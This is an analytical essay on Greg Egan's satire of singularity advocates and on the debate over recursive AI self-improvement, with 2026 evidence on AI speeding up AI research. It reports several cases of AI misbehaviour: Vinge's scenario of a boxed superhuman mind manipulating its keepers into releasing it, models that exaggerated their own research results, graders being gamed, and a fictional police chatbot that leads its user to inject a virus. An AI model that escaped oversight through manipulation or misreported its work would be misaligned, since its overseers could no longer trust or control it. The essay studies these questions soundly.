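Two other people in the novel want more from technology than Martin does. Nate Caplan turns up at Nasim's door, announces that his IQ is 160, and offers her half a million dollars to be the first person she uploads. As she pushes the door shut, he tells her she can always reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. Churchland, a billionaire, has lost patience with uploading and is leaning towards the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which promises that recursive self-improvement will produce a godlike being within weeks or perhaps hours. He also worries about the kind of superintelligence that Al Qaeda would build if nobody got there first. Daniel Cliff tells Dehghani nearly the same thing.

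Nasim calls the project Bullshit Squared. Fifteen years later, its spokesman says it will have a "Class Three Emergent Godlet" in another five years. He is certain the godlet will be kind because, by definition, each one is more benign and more intelligent than the last. By the time Churchland dies, the project has produced no godlet and has turned his five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage".

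*Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, a LessWrong post, identified the targets. Caplan's blog stands for Overcoming Bias, where Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote. The Bootstrap Project stands for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), where Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI. Caplan shares his surname with Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's. The post pointed out that Yudkowsky was one of Egan's greatest admirers. He had called Egan's *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written, and said that *Diaspora* changed his whole train of thought about the singularity.

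The post quoted a review that found the satire feeble because Egan was too nice and not a good enough mimic. Some readers took the satire calmly, and one found the character Caplan almost flattering. Another complained more seriously that Egan was warning that brain-derived software could be a moral disaster while mocking some of the few people already organising to prevent AI disasters.

The complaint is fair, because Yudkowsky's argument for Friendly AI was that a powerful machine will not be kind unless somebody works out how to make it so, while Egan's spokesman is certain that it will be kind by definition. Egan's satire of the timetable is more accurate, since people in any field would recognise a project that is always five years from success and needs money until then.

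Later events have gone against both Egan's satire and its target. The real institute never had five billion dollars and never built its machine. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and now campaigns to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Using a different method, other organisations have spent far more than Churchland did and have achieved a great deal.

Egan gave his reasons more directly in an online comment soon after *Zendegi*, accusing Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom of inventing probabilities for very unlikely scenarios and adjusting them until their own projects came out as the best use of anybody's money. The objection works against someone who multiplies a made-up chance of one in a billion by trillions of future lives, but much less well against someone who thinks the danger is quite likely.

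He returned to the subject in "Death and the Gorgon", which *Asimov's Science Fiction* published in its first issue of 2024. Beth, a sheriff in small-town Colorado, investigates the collapse of a mine that held a hundred frozen heads. Many belonged to dying people who had won free cryonic preservation in a lottery run by Optimized Giving, a charity devoted to humanity's distant future. The lottery hides a murder business, in which terminally ill recruits carry out contract killings in exchange for preservation.

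*Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"* is a review by a reader who admits to belonging to the subculture Egan mocks. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and Optimized Giving, the charity in Egan's story, stands for the branch that gives priority to people who do not exist yet. The reviewer accepts much of the portrait. Egan's characters complain that the charity ignores climate change and treats every delay in colonising space as mass murder, and the reviewer calls the second charge only a rather unkind summary of a paper by Bostrom. The fictional charity arranges murders, which no real charity does, but effective altruists did take money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange turned out to be an enormous fraud.

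The reviewer objected that Egan argues very little. His narrator dismisses conquering AIs and simulated universes as clichés from old science fiction, but a science fiction writer ought to know that an idea from old stories can still be true. The reviewer found an argument in one passage, where Beth compares people who think they control the happiness of the next trillion years to a child who expects to beat the speed of light by twirling a rope millions of miles long. The rope doesn't behave as the child imagines, and a charity's influence on the distant future may similarly fade.

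Beth ends by describing the struggle to make computers competent enough to bring down "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent". The reviewer wondered why Egan found this belief so foolish, when he had already written "Crystal Nights", in which software outwits its creator. Egan could answer that the Phites, the software in that story, were quick but not godlike. He said in Metamagician3000's *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) that science could dethrone humanity only so far, because he thinks all minds capable of abstract reasoning share the same basic powers. Believers in superintelligence disagree, but the Phites didn't need it to outwit their creator, Daniel Cliff, who ended up in a hospital bed.

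The story is more persuasive about small failures. Beth's deputy, Ken, is devoted to Sherlock, a police version of ChatGPT that jokes with him and writes a rap about their partnership. Ken goes undercover as a dying believer called DarkCardinal, and Sherlock supplies his lines. A member of the charity hands him a vial, says it contains a deadly virus and tells him to inject it. Sherlock replies that DarkCardinal would think it over and then do it, so Ken injects himself.

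Readers of the review argued about whether a good model would let this happen. One expected it to notice that injecting a virus is dangerous. Another replied that a model asked what a cultist would do has good reason to answer that question, and would give the opposite answer if Ken asked what he should do. The second explanation does not depend on Sherlock being stupid, so the danger could outlast the models of 2024, whose limits are the source of much of the story's humour.

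### Brain maps and language models

The later part of *Zendegi* is set in 2027 and 2028, so its forecast can soon be checked. Egan said in a 2009 interview that brain mapping might be the most promising new technology in development. In the novel, brain mapping leads to the first convincing artificial characters while attempts to build intelligence from scratch produce nothing, but by 2026 nearly the reverse had happened.

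In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple simulation in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. When they switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted neurons that real flies use to start feeding. Nasim reaches roughly the same stage with her finches, where simulating one set of pathways reproduces one piece of behaviour.

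Mammal brains are much harder to map. In April 2025 the American MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 84,000 neurons and half a billion connections. The researchers had first recorded many of those neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare the cells' activity with their connections. A mouse's whole brain is about five hundred times as large as that sample. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of a similar volume of human brain, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images of it at the same level of detail would fill some 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives.

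Checking is another obstacle. Computers trace most of the wiring, but people have to correct their mistakes, which took an estimated 33 person-years for the fly's brain. At the same rate per neuron, a mouse's brain, with about 70 million neurons, would take more than 16,000 person-years. Better software should greatly reduce this.

A wiring diagram is also only part of what a simulation needs. Biologists published the wiring of the small worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that behaves like the whole animal. The diagram shows which cells touch. It leaves out how strongly each cell affects the next, how chemicals in the surrounding fluid change the cells' behaviour, and how the connections change as the animal learns.

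Side-loading was supposed to get round this by recording living people. The real Human Connectome Project was funded, and it scanned about 1,200 volunteers by MRI. But its scans of brain activity could not pick out anything smaller than about two millimetres across, a space that can hold more than 100,000 neurons. Recordings that coarse could hardly capture how Azimi kicks a ball, let alone how Martin behaves as a father.

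Language models succeeded first because they didn't need any of this. Their developers had an enormous amount of human writing already in digital form, and could improve the models by adding text and computing power. Their method still resembles Nasim's two steps. They train a general model on the writing of millions of people, most of whom it will never imitate individually, and then anyone can adjust it to write more like one person with a fairly small amount of material.

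In 2024 Joon Sung Park of Stanford and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. Without using any brain scans, they gave the transcripts to a language model that answered questions in each person's place. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the copies matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. But the survey measured opinions, which Virtual Martin also seems to have had. It failed in how it treated a child, which a questionnaire would not have detected.

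Relatives have already tried making this sort of copy. The journalist James Vlahos recorded the life story of his father, who was dying of lung cancer, and in 2017 described the Dadbot, a chatbot he had built from it. He then started a company to do the same for others. Egan had already imagined a similar service in "Crystal Nights", where one of Daniel Cliff's rivals sells AfterLife. Its dying clients give long interviews to software that builds avatars for their families to talk to. Daniel considers it cheesy and returns to inflicting famines on his simulated creatures.

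## Whether a machine can keep making itself smarter

Egan's fictional Bootstrap Project promised to create a godlike being through recursive self-improvement, but all it did was pay salaries. Ted Chiang also doubts that recursive self-improvement would work, and he explained why in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay for *The New Yorker*. Other writers have since responded to him, and researchers have published the first measurements of AI systems doing AI research.

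### Chiang's case

Chiang compared I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with St Anselm's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. Anselm held that God is the greatest being anyone can imagine and that a God who did not exist would be less great than one who did, so God must exist. Critics reply that nobody can define a being into existence. Chiang thought Good had done something similar, because Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine already includes skill at designing machines.

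The comparison is an effective objection to the claim that Good's definition shows such a machine is possible. It is less effective against the rest of his reasoning, where the open question is how large each improvement will be.

Chiang then imagined the process in people, using IQ as the single number that the theory seems to need. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise another person from 300 to 350. That person would solve the harder problem of getting from 350 to 400, and so on. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, yet none of them has raised anybody from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. Perhaps raising someone's IQ requires an IQ of 300, but even then such a person might only be able to raise everybody else to 200, and the process would end there.

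Human brains are a poor test of whether a machine can keep making itself smarter, because nobody can edit a brain the way developers can edit a neural network. Developers can add neurons to the network, or train a thousand identical copies in different ways and keep the copy that learned most.

Chiang noted that some believers expect to raise a system's intelligence without understanding it, by finding what he called "intelligence knobs". He wasn't sure there were many good candidates. He examined one, speed, by imagining a program as able as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster than a person for a year. If a person writes a thousand lines of code a day, the program would write 36.5 million lines in that year, fewer than the 45 million reportedly in Windows XP. He saw no reason to think it would make a breakthrough in AI research, since an average programmer might not make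 one in a century.

That is a good argument about running a finished program faster. But researchers at OpenAI had reported in January 2020 that language models improve smoothly and predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more text with more computing power. Developers have been scaling up their models in these ways ever since. This does not settle whether a machine can keep making itself smarter, because people have supplied most of the money and chips, and a machine that improves itself would have to find further ways to improve.

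One of Chiang's examples is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer has a slow compiler, CompilerZero, and writes the code for a better one. CompilerZero translates this code into CompilerOne, which produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because CompilerZero made it. The programmer then gives CompilerOne its own code to translate. The result, CompilerTwo, produces fast programs and also runs fast. The program has improved itself, but it can't do so again, because CompilerTwo, given the same code, only makes a copy of itself.

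In Chiang's example, a compiler that recompiles itself stops improving because its code contains only what the programmer knew about compilers, and translating it again adds nothing. A machine doing research could run experiments and learn something its makers did not know. The example refutes the idea that a program gets better merely by working on itself, but it doesn't apply to a program that makes discoveries.

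Chiang also argued that general-purpose systems are hard to improve. A compiler for Halide, a language used only for image processing, can match or beat a human programmer because its designers know what it is for. A general-purpose compiler has trouble doing this. The AI programs he described were also specialized, for playing chess or answering quiz questions, and he asked for evidence that anybody could keep improving a system for every situation at once.

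The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since given an answer in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He noted that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Similarly, researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models then became useful in many other fields. These examples show that one idea can improve many abilities at once, but not that improvement has no limit.

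### Why Chiang thinks civilisations do better

Chiang accepted recursive self-improvement in one case, human civilisation as a whole. People born ten thousand years ago could learn as well as people born today, but they had fewer tools for thinking. Someone who multiplies with Arabic numerals will do better than someone using Roman ones without being any cleverer. Inventing calculus did not make Isaac Newton more intelligent, and the people who gained most from it were those who later built on it.

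Innovation depends on many people drawing on one another's work. James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, kept working for decades, but other people invented DNA sequencing and the chemical reaction that made it cheap to copy DNA. Chiang doubted that software copies of Watson and Crick, running at a hundred times normal speed, would have done as well as the world's biologists.

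He accepted that AI programs might replace those biologists, but thought it would take something like a civilisation of programs. Only one person in several thousand can earn a doctorate in physics, so a developer might have to create thousands of human-equivalent programs to get one physicist. Matching all of humanity's innovation might take close to eight billion programs.

Copying weakens this estimate, since a company has to create its physicist only once. The models that now solve famous open problems in mathematics were built without a population of billions of artificial people. But they learned from the writing of real people, which fits Chiang's view that individual minds owe most of their power to civilisation.

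The larger group also does not always win. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites the 1999 chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "the World", in which tens of thousands of people voted over the internet on each reply. The match is a weak argument against Chiang because research is easier than a chess game to divide among many people, but it shows that a crowd of moderate players may not play as well as one excellent player.

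### A theory of everything good

Robin Hanson attacked the idea of intelligence as a single quantity ten years before Chiang. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagined someone who discovers a grand unified theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer, sexier and better organised, and also to improve the theory. After a few rounds, this person can win any election or raise any army, so it becomes very important that they are nice.

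Nobody worries about a runaway increase in "betterness", because "better" covers many different things that people want. Hanson thought "intelligent" worked the same way. An intelligent machine, company or nation has many useful abilities, and making it broadly smarter means improving them one by one, which is slow. He made an exception for removing a handicap, as when a drug wears off and a person improves at nearly everything. In an earlier post he compared minds to cities, which work well because people got thousands of details right, so nobody expects one brilliant theory to make existing cities obsolete.

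The training of language models looks more like a theory of betterness than Hanson expected. One method, applied with more text and computing power, improved coding, translation and essay writing together. But it took contributions from thousands of people, and no laboratory has gained a large lead over all the others.

Hanson accepted that growth could be fast. In a 2017 post he wrote that an economy run by software might double every month. But he objected to the story in which one small team's machine becomes more powerful in days or weeks than the rest of the world combined, so that laws and competitors can no longer restrain it. In the same post he estimated that machines capable of doing most jobs were several centuries away unless somebody first copied human brains, an estimate few people would defend now.

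### When the problem grows faster than the solver

Ramez Naam, who writes novels about brain implants and has taught at Singularity University, made a mathematical version of the objection in two guest essays on Charles Stross's blog in 2014. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* begins with incentives. Naam agreed with Stross that nobody wants a car that might ask for a raise, and argued that building a sentient machine would be an "epic research project" of unknown length with no obvious return.

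Naam's other argument is that each increase in intelligence may be harder to design than the last. Computers now offer trillions of times more power per dollar than when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Naam supposed that designing minds is similar and that the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence wanted, so a mind twice as intelligent would take four times the work.

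His example runs as follows:

1. A team of people, whose combined intelligence is 1, builds an AI with intelligence 2.
2. The AI can do twice the work of the team in the same time. Under the square rule, twice the work gives √2 times the result, so its successor has intelligence 2.83, a gain of 41 percent.
3. The successor designs one with intelligence 3.36, a gain of 19 percent.
4. The gains go on shrinking, and the series approaches 4 without passing it.

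In Naam's first essay, the AI doubles its intelligence once and stops. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes an earlier version in which the AI's first successor is only 70 percent as intelligent as the AI. In the second essay, Naam reported that a reader, Paul Baumbart, had tried various degrees of difficulty in a spreadsheet, and that almost no rule steeper than a straight line led to a runaway.

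The plateau depends on assuming that each generation gets the same fixed period of work and starts its design from scratch. Real engineers keep what their predecessors built and only have to work on the improvements. If Naam's AI did that, its intelligence would keep rising by equal amounts forever, but it still wouldn't take off.

Gwern objected that a problem's difficulty in theory is often a poor guide to its difficulty in practice. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a very hard problem, but by 2007 a computer had found a tour of 1.9 million places that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Naam had also mentioned protein folding as a problem that had resisted decades of computing. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins well enough to be useful, without simulating the physics exactly. A machine trying to improve itself can also settle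 for a good design instead of the best one.

Naam's other example was Intel, which used the brains of tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processors to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. This helped sustain Moore's Law, but each doubling took about as long as the last, and no intelligence explosion followed.

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took more than eighteen times as much research effort by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings in between, so each took roughly 15 percent more research than the one before. This supports Naam less than it seems to, because Intel's engineers did not think any faster when the chips improved. If they had been programs running on those chips, and their speed had doubled each time while the work grew by only 15 percent,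 each doubling would have taken 1.15 ÷ 2, or 57.5 percent, as long as the last. If the first doubling took two years, the whole infinite series would end in about 4.7 years, compared with 4 years if the difficulty had not risen at all.

No real chip company could do this, because it also needs factories, and those don't get faster when somebody thinks faster. But the calculation shows that sceptics have to prove improvement gets harder at least as fast as the improver gets better, not just that it gets harder.

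### A takeoff without an explosion

The novelist William Hertling accepted much of Naam's case but still expected a singularity. In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) gave another reason to doubt a hard takeoff, which is that an AI would have to test its ideas. Suppose the first AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 improvements to try, each of which takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else has got worse. One round would take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. The AI could not save time by running the tests in parallel, because each would need another 10,000 computers.

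After that, he thought, ordinary progress in hardware would be enough. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the same AI needs 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. Chess had already followed this pattern. By 2014 millions of ordinary computers could beat the strongest human players, while perhaps a few thousand people played at a very strong level. Within twenty years of the first AI there would be a civilisation of them, thinking faster than people and with different motives, even if none had designed a better version of itself.

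He also disputed Naam's claim about incentives. When he asked a conference audience who would want Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend, more than half raised their hands. He thought a useful customer service agent would need goals and some motivation to meet them.

Developers now try most ideas on small models before risking a large training run, so each test takes far fewer resources than Hertling's testing argument assumed. But experiments still take computing power, and a laboratory can have more ideas than it has the computing power to try. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls neglecting this problem "thinkism". He argues that a superhuman AI could not think its way to immortality, because it would have to wait for many generations of experiments on living things. His point is much stronger for medicine than for software, where an experiment may take hours.

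### The proportionality thesis

David Chalmers had identified the assumption on which all this depends, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its makers can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on, enough steps lead to superintelligence. If the gain instead halves at each step, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the total never reaches 22 percent.

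Chalmers thought each step in a machine's self-improvement might well be larger than the last. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported. The Turing example supports his point because it is one comparison within the narrow range of human ability, and the thesis has to hold repeatedly, up to minds far beyond that range. Diminishing returns might not set in until the tenth step. Turing also depended on teachers, colleagues and a century of earlier mathematics, as Chiang would point out.

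Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is strong against anyone who is sure an intelligence explosion will happen. It doesn't show that the thesis is false, and a government deciding how to prepare cannot dismiss it just because its supporters haven't proved it.

### One formula for the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to one number. Let *I* stand for ability, and suppose that it changes according to

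dI/dt = c · I^k

The left side is the speed at which ability grows. The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and *k* sets how strongly ability speeds up its own growth. If *k* is 0, a smarter machine improves no faster than a less capable one. If *k* is 1, ability grows by a constant percentage, as with compound interest. If *k* is more than 1, that percentage rises as ability grows.

Starting at *I* = 1, with *c* = 0.1 a year, ability grows like this:

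| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.80 |
| k = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 6.69 |
| k = 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 400 |

The value in the last row becomes infinite at year 20. In his debate with George Dvorsky, Naam insisted that a singularity in the mathematical sense is a value that jumps from a finite number to infinity (Dvorsky and Naam), and only a *k* above 1 produces one. Nothing in the physical world becomes infinite, so *k* would have to fall before year 20. Sensible people can still disagree, because the three cases in the table are almost identical after a year.

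Doubling time is the best way to tell the cases apart. With *k* = 1, every doubling takes about 6.9 years. With *k* = 0.5, the first takes 8.3 years and the second 11.7. With *k* = 1.5, the first three take 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 years.

The writers fit into the formula as follows:

- Vinge expected each generation of machines to arrive on a shorter time scale than the last, so his *k* is above 1.
- Chalmers's proportionality thesis gives *k* = 1 if every generation takes equally long to design, and more if cleverer designers also work faster.
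- Naam's square rule gives *k* = 0 if designers can build on earlier work. The extra work needed for each gain rises in step with the designer's ability, and the two cancel.
- Chiang thinks that a single mind's ability does almost nothing to raise itself, so *c* is close to zero and *k* hardly matters. For civilisation he says that the rate of innovation is increasing, which makes *k* more than 0.
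- Hanson doubts that one machine has a single *I* at all. His software economy, doubling every month, has *k* = 1 and an enormous *c*.
- Hertling's takeoff works with any *k*, because cheaper hardware does the job from outside.

Thorstad's position is that nobody has earned the right to a *k* of 1 or more over a long range.

The chip figures, if the designers had been programs, would give a *k* of about 1.8, which is why the series ended so soon.

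The formula leaves out money, chips, data and experiments, and it assumes that *k* stays the same however clever the machine becomes. It also leaves out any decision to stop. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the leading laboratories to slow down together.

The value of *k* also depends on the choice of scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program's rating rises by 100 points every year, its rating grows at a constant speed and *k* is 0. But the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows by the same factor every year, so on that scale *k* is 1. Anyone who reports a value of *k* therefore has to say what *I* measures, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

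### What the money bought

Naam's argument about incentives has held up worst. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, and that a leading model costs billions of dollars. OpenAI hopes to have a model that can do the work of an AI researcher by March 2028, so companies are now paying for the ability represented by *I* in the formula.

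Naam predicted a big market for an AI secretary that could take complex instructions, and thought it could be "all artifice", with no sentience. Companies now sell something close to this. He was right about the lack of demand for sentience, but he mistook it for a lack of demand for general ability.

AI now does most of the programming at the leading laboratories. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei, who had predicted that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, said in February 2026 that this had happened at Anthropic, though not yet everywhere. Models can also finish longer tasks than before. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts that time at about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours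 in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

This growth was very fast, but we can't estimate *k* from it. Computing power grew a thousandfold over the same years, and the models that wrote code in 2022 contributed little to building those of 2023. Most of the growth came from human work and spending.

### Two laboratories' worth of evidence

The best evidence of machines speeding up their own improvement comes from Anthropic. METR's researchers worked with the company's data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.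 METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the extra speed came from using AI.

If ability helps to raise ability, this is how it should look from inside a company. The cause could be a *k* above 1. But the models may instead have crossed a threshold, from being little use to a researcher to being a great help, which would raise *c* once and let growth continue at the new rate. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

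Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the gain. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better than it is. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it had no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

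In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, a much larger figure than METR's. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, individuals could gain twelvefold while the company gained only twofold, because a programmer who finishes sooner may still have to wait for an experiment to run. The gap between the two numbers gives a rough idea of how much the formula misses by counting only thought.

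Outside forecasters had expected less. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Other tests have found that the machines are still poor at coming up with the ideas. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models exaggerated their results in their reports. Two newer models got further, but they already knew of the human method and still did not solve the whole task.

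In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The papers' human authors, who already knew what they had found, graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the subtitle of Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the evidence as only "early".

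These results are more compatible than they seem. Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed because AI can now program tirelessly for people with ideas. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). As long as this is true, the loop in Good's argument still depends on people.

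Public contests show the same division of labour. In one, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A person's original research on a better training rule, Muon, cut the time by 21 percent in October 2024. In January 2026 an AI system improved a piece of code used in AlphaFold by more than 15 percent over the best human versions, though the engineers who had set the task said its strategy was like that of the best people, "but executed better". *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, compares such gains to fruit on a tree, with shallow optimisations hanging lowest. If AI systems can pick only the low fruit, they will speed research up for a while and then help less, and *k* will look higher now than it turns out to be.

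### Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing that AI systems could not replace workers because they do not learn on the job. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he announced that he had changed his mind. He now thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" (Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*), and expects them to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

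He still says that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that a model which can solve famous problems in mathematics can't edit his videos. The speed of progress in mathematics changed his mind, and he attributes that speed to computers being able to check proofs. He thinks AI research is similar, because a developer can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. Models could therefore practise research as they practised mathematics. He expects this to produce as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

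One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing the measure takes most of the effort, because a model can raise its score on any measure without becoming more useful, and somebody has to notice and fix the problem. Patel answered that real improvements in a general learning method show up on many measures at once, so gaming one of them would not help much. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better training data explained more of the progress in text prediction since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from methods of filtering and generating text, which AI researchers routinely develop and AI could develop too.

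This answers Wu well for text prediction but less well for everything else. Models already learn to produce whatever their graders reward, and a research model might improve its scores on all of Patel's measures and still learn to game the next one.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described a "software-only singularity" in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on 27 November. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays about the same, but better AI systems use it more efficiently to make still better ones. The loop runs for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and it might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening in the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify a higher estimate. His median date for full automation is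 2040.

His opponent was Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he said he was somewhat unsure whether progress would then accelerate a lot. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on more than he had thought. Neither thought the difference between 20 and 50 percent was very large, and both thought the world needs a plan either way.

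Erdil is less sceptical than Chiang. He expects that next year AI systems will beat any video game and fold laundry at about human speed. His median forecast of 2040 still implies that by then machines will do the work Chiang thought would stay with people for the foreseeable future.

### What would settle it

A direct test would hold everything constant except the machine. A laboratory would give a model a fixed amount of computing power and a month to improve the way models are trained, without human help. It would then train a successor using whatever the model found, give the successor the same time and computing power, and repeat.

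Suppose the first model raises ability by 10 percent. If *k* is 1, every later model does the same. If *k* is 1.5, the monthly gain will have risen to 14 percent by the time ability has doubled, and if *k* is 0.5, it will have fallen to 7 percent. Nobody could tell these cases apart after the first round or two, because the differences begin at about half a percentage point and luck in finding ideas would easily hide them. The laboratory would also have to use problems with answers absent from the models' training data, because otherwise a newer model might only be reproducing what people had already discovered.

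The test would be expensive, and it would not settle what happens over a much longer range, which is Thorstad's objection. A cheaper measure would be the number of research jobs that models can do alone. Epoch AI has begun such a count, dividing the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. A company that automated every task would know when people were no longer doing the work, but not whether the returns were growing or shrinking.

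Companies have the best chance of running the full test, but they have reasons not to publish the result. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would have been commercially damaging and could have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

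## Whether some minds would be beyond human understanding

A machine could improve itself quickly and still have thoughts that people can follow once it explains them, or improve slowly and end up beyond anyone's comprehension. Vernor Vinge expected both rapid improvement and minds that people could not understand, and his 1993 essay distinguished two ways a mind might exceed a human one. "Weak superhumanity" would be a human-like mind that only runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, which he admitted was hard to describe.

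Vinge described weak superhumanity, a mind like a human's but much faster, while arguing that nobody could confine a superhuman machine. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. In five minutes of the masters' time, the prisoner would have nine and a half years to think of "helpful advice" that happened to result in release. Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 years, and he believed that a mind that never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand.

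Vinge illustrated strong superhumanity by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He implied that it would not, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might get further. If some possible minds are to people as people are to dogs, extra time would not help people catch up.

Vinge said little about what such minds would do differently, and most of it concerned communication. He expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate much faster than speech and writing allow when they needed to, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to fit a problem. A thought that such beings could share whole might reach a human only as an enormous document.

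### Egan's notebook

Greg Egan's view, cognitive universality, is that all general minds share the same basic powers and differ only in speed and memory. In his interview on Metamagician3000, he compared two of his computers, a 1988 Amiga 500 and a 2008 iMac. The iMac was far faster and had at least a gigabyte of memory, which would fill about 1,200 of the Amiga's floppy disks. But Egan said that if he had the patience to swap disks all day, the Amiga could do anything the iMac could except respond to outside events in real time.

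One computer can imitate another by keeping a record of everything in the other's memory, reading that machine's next instruction, working out what the instruction would do and updating the record. Any computer that can store numbers, combine them and choose its next step according to the result can do this, given enough memory. Computer scientists call such a machine Turing complete.

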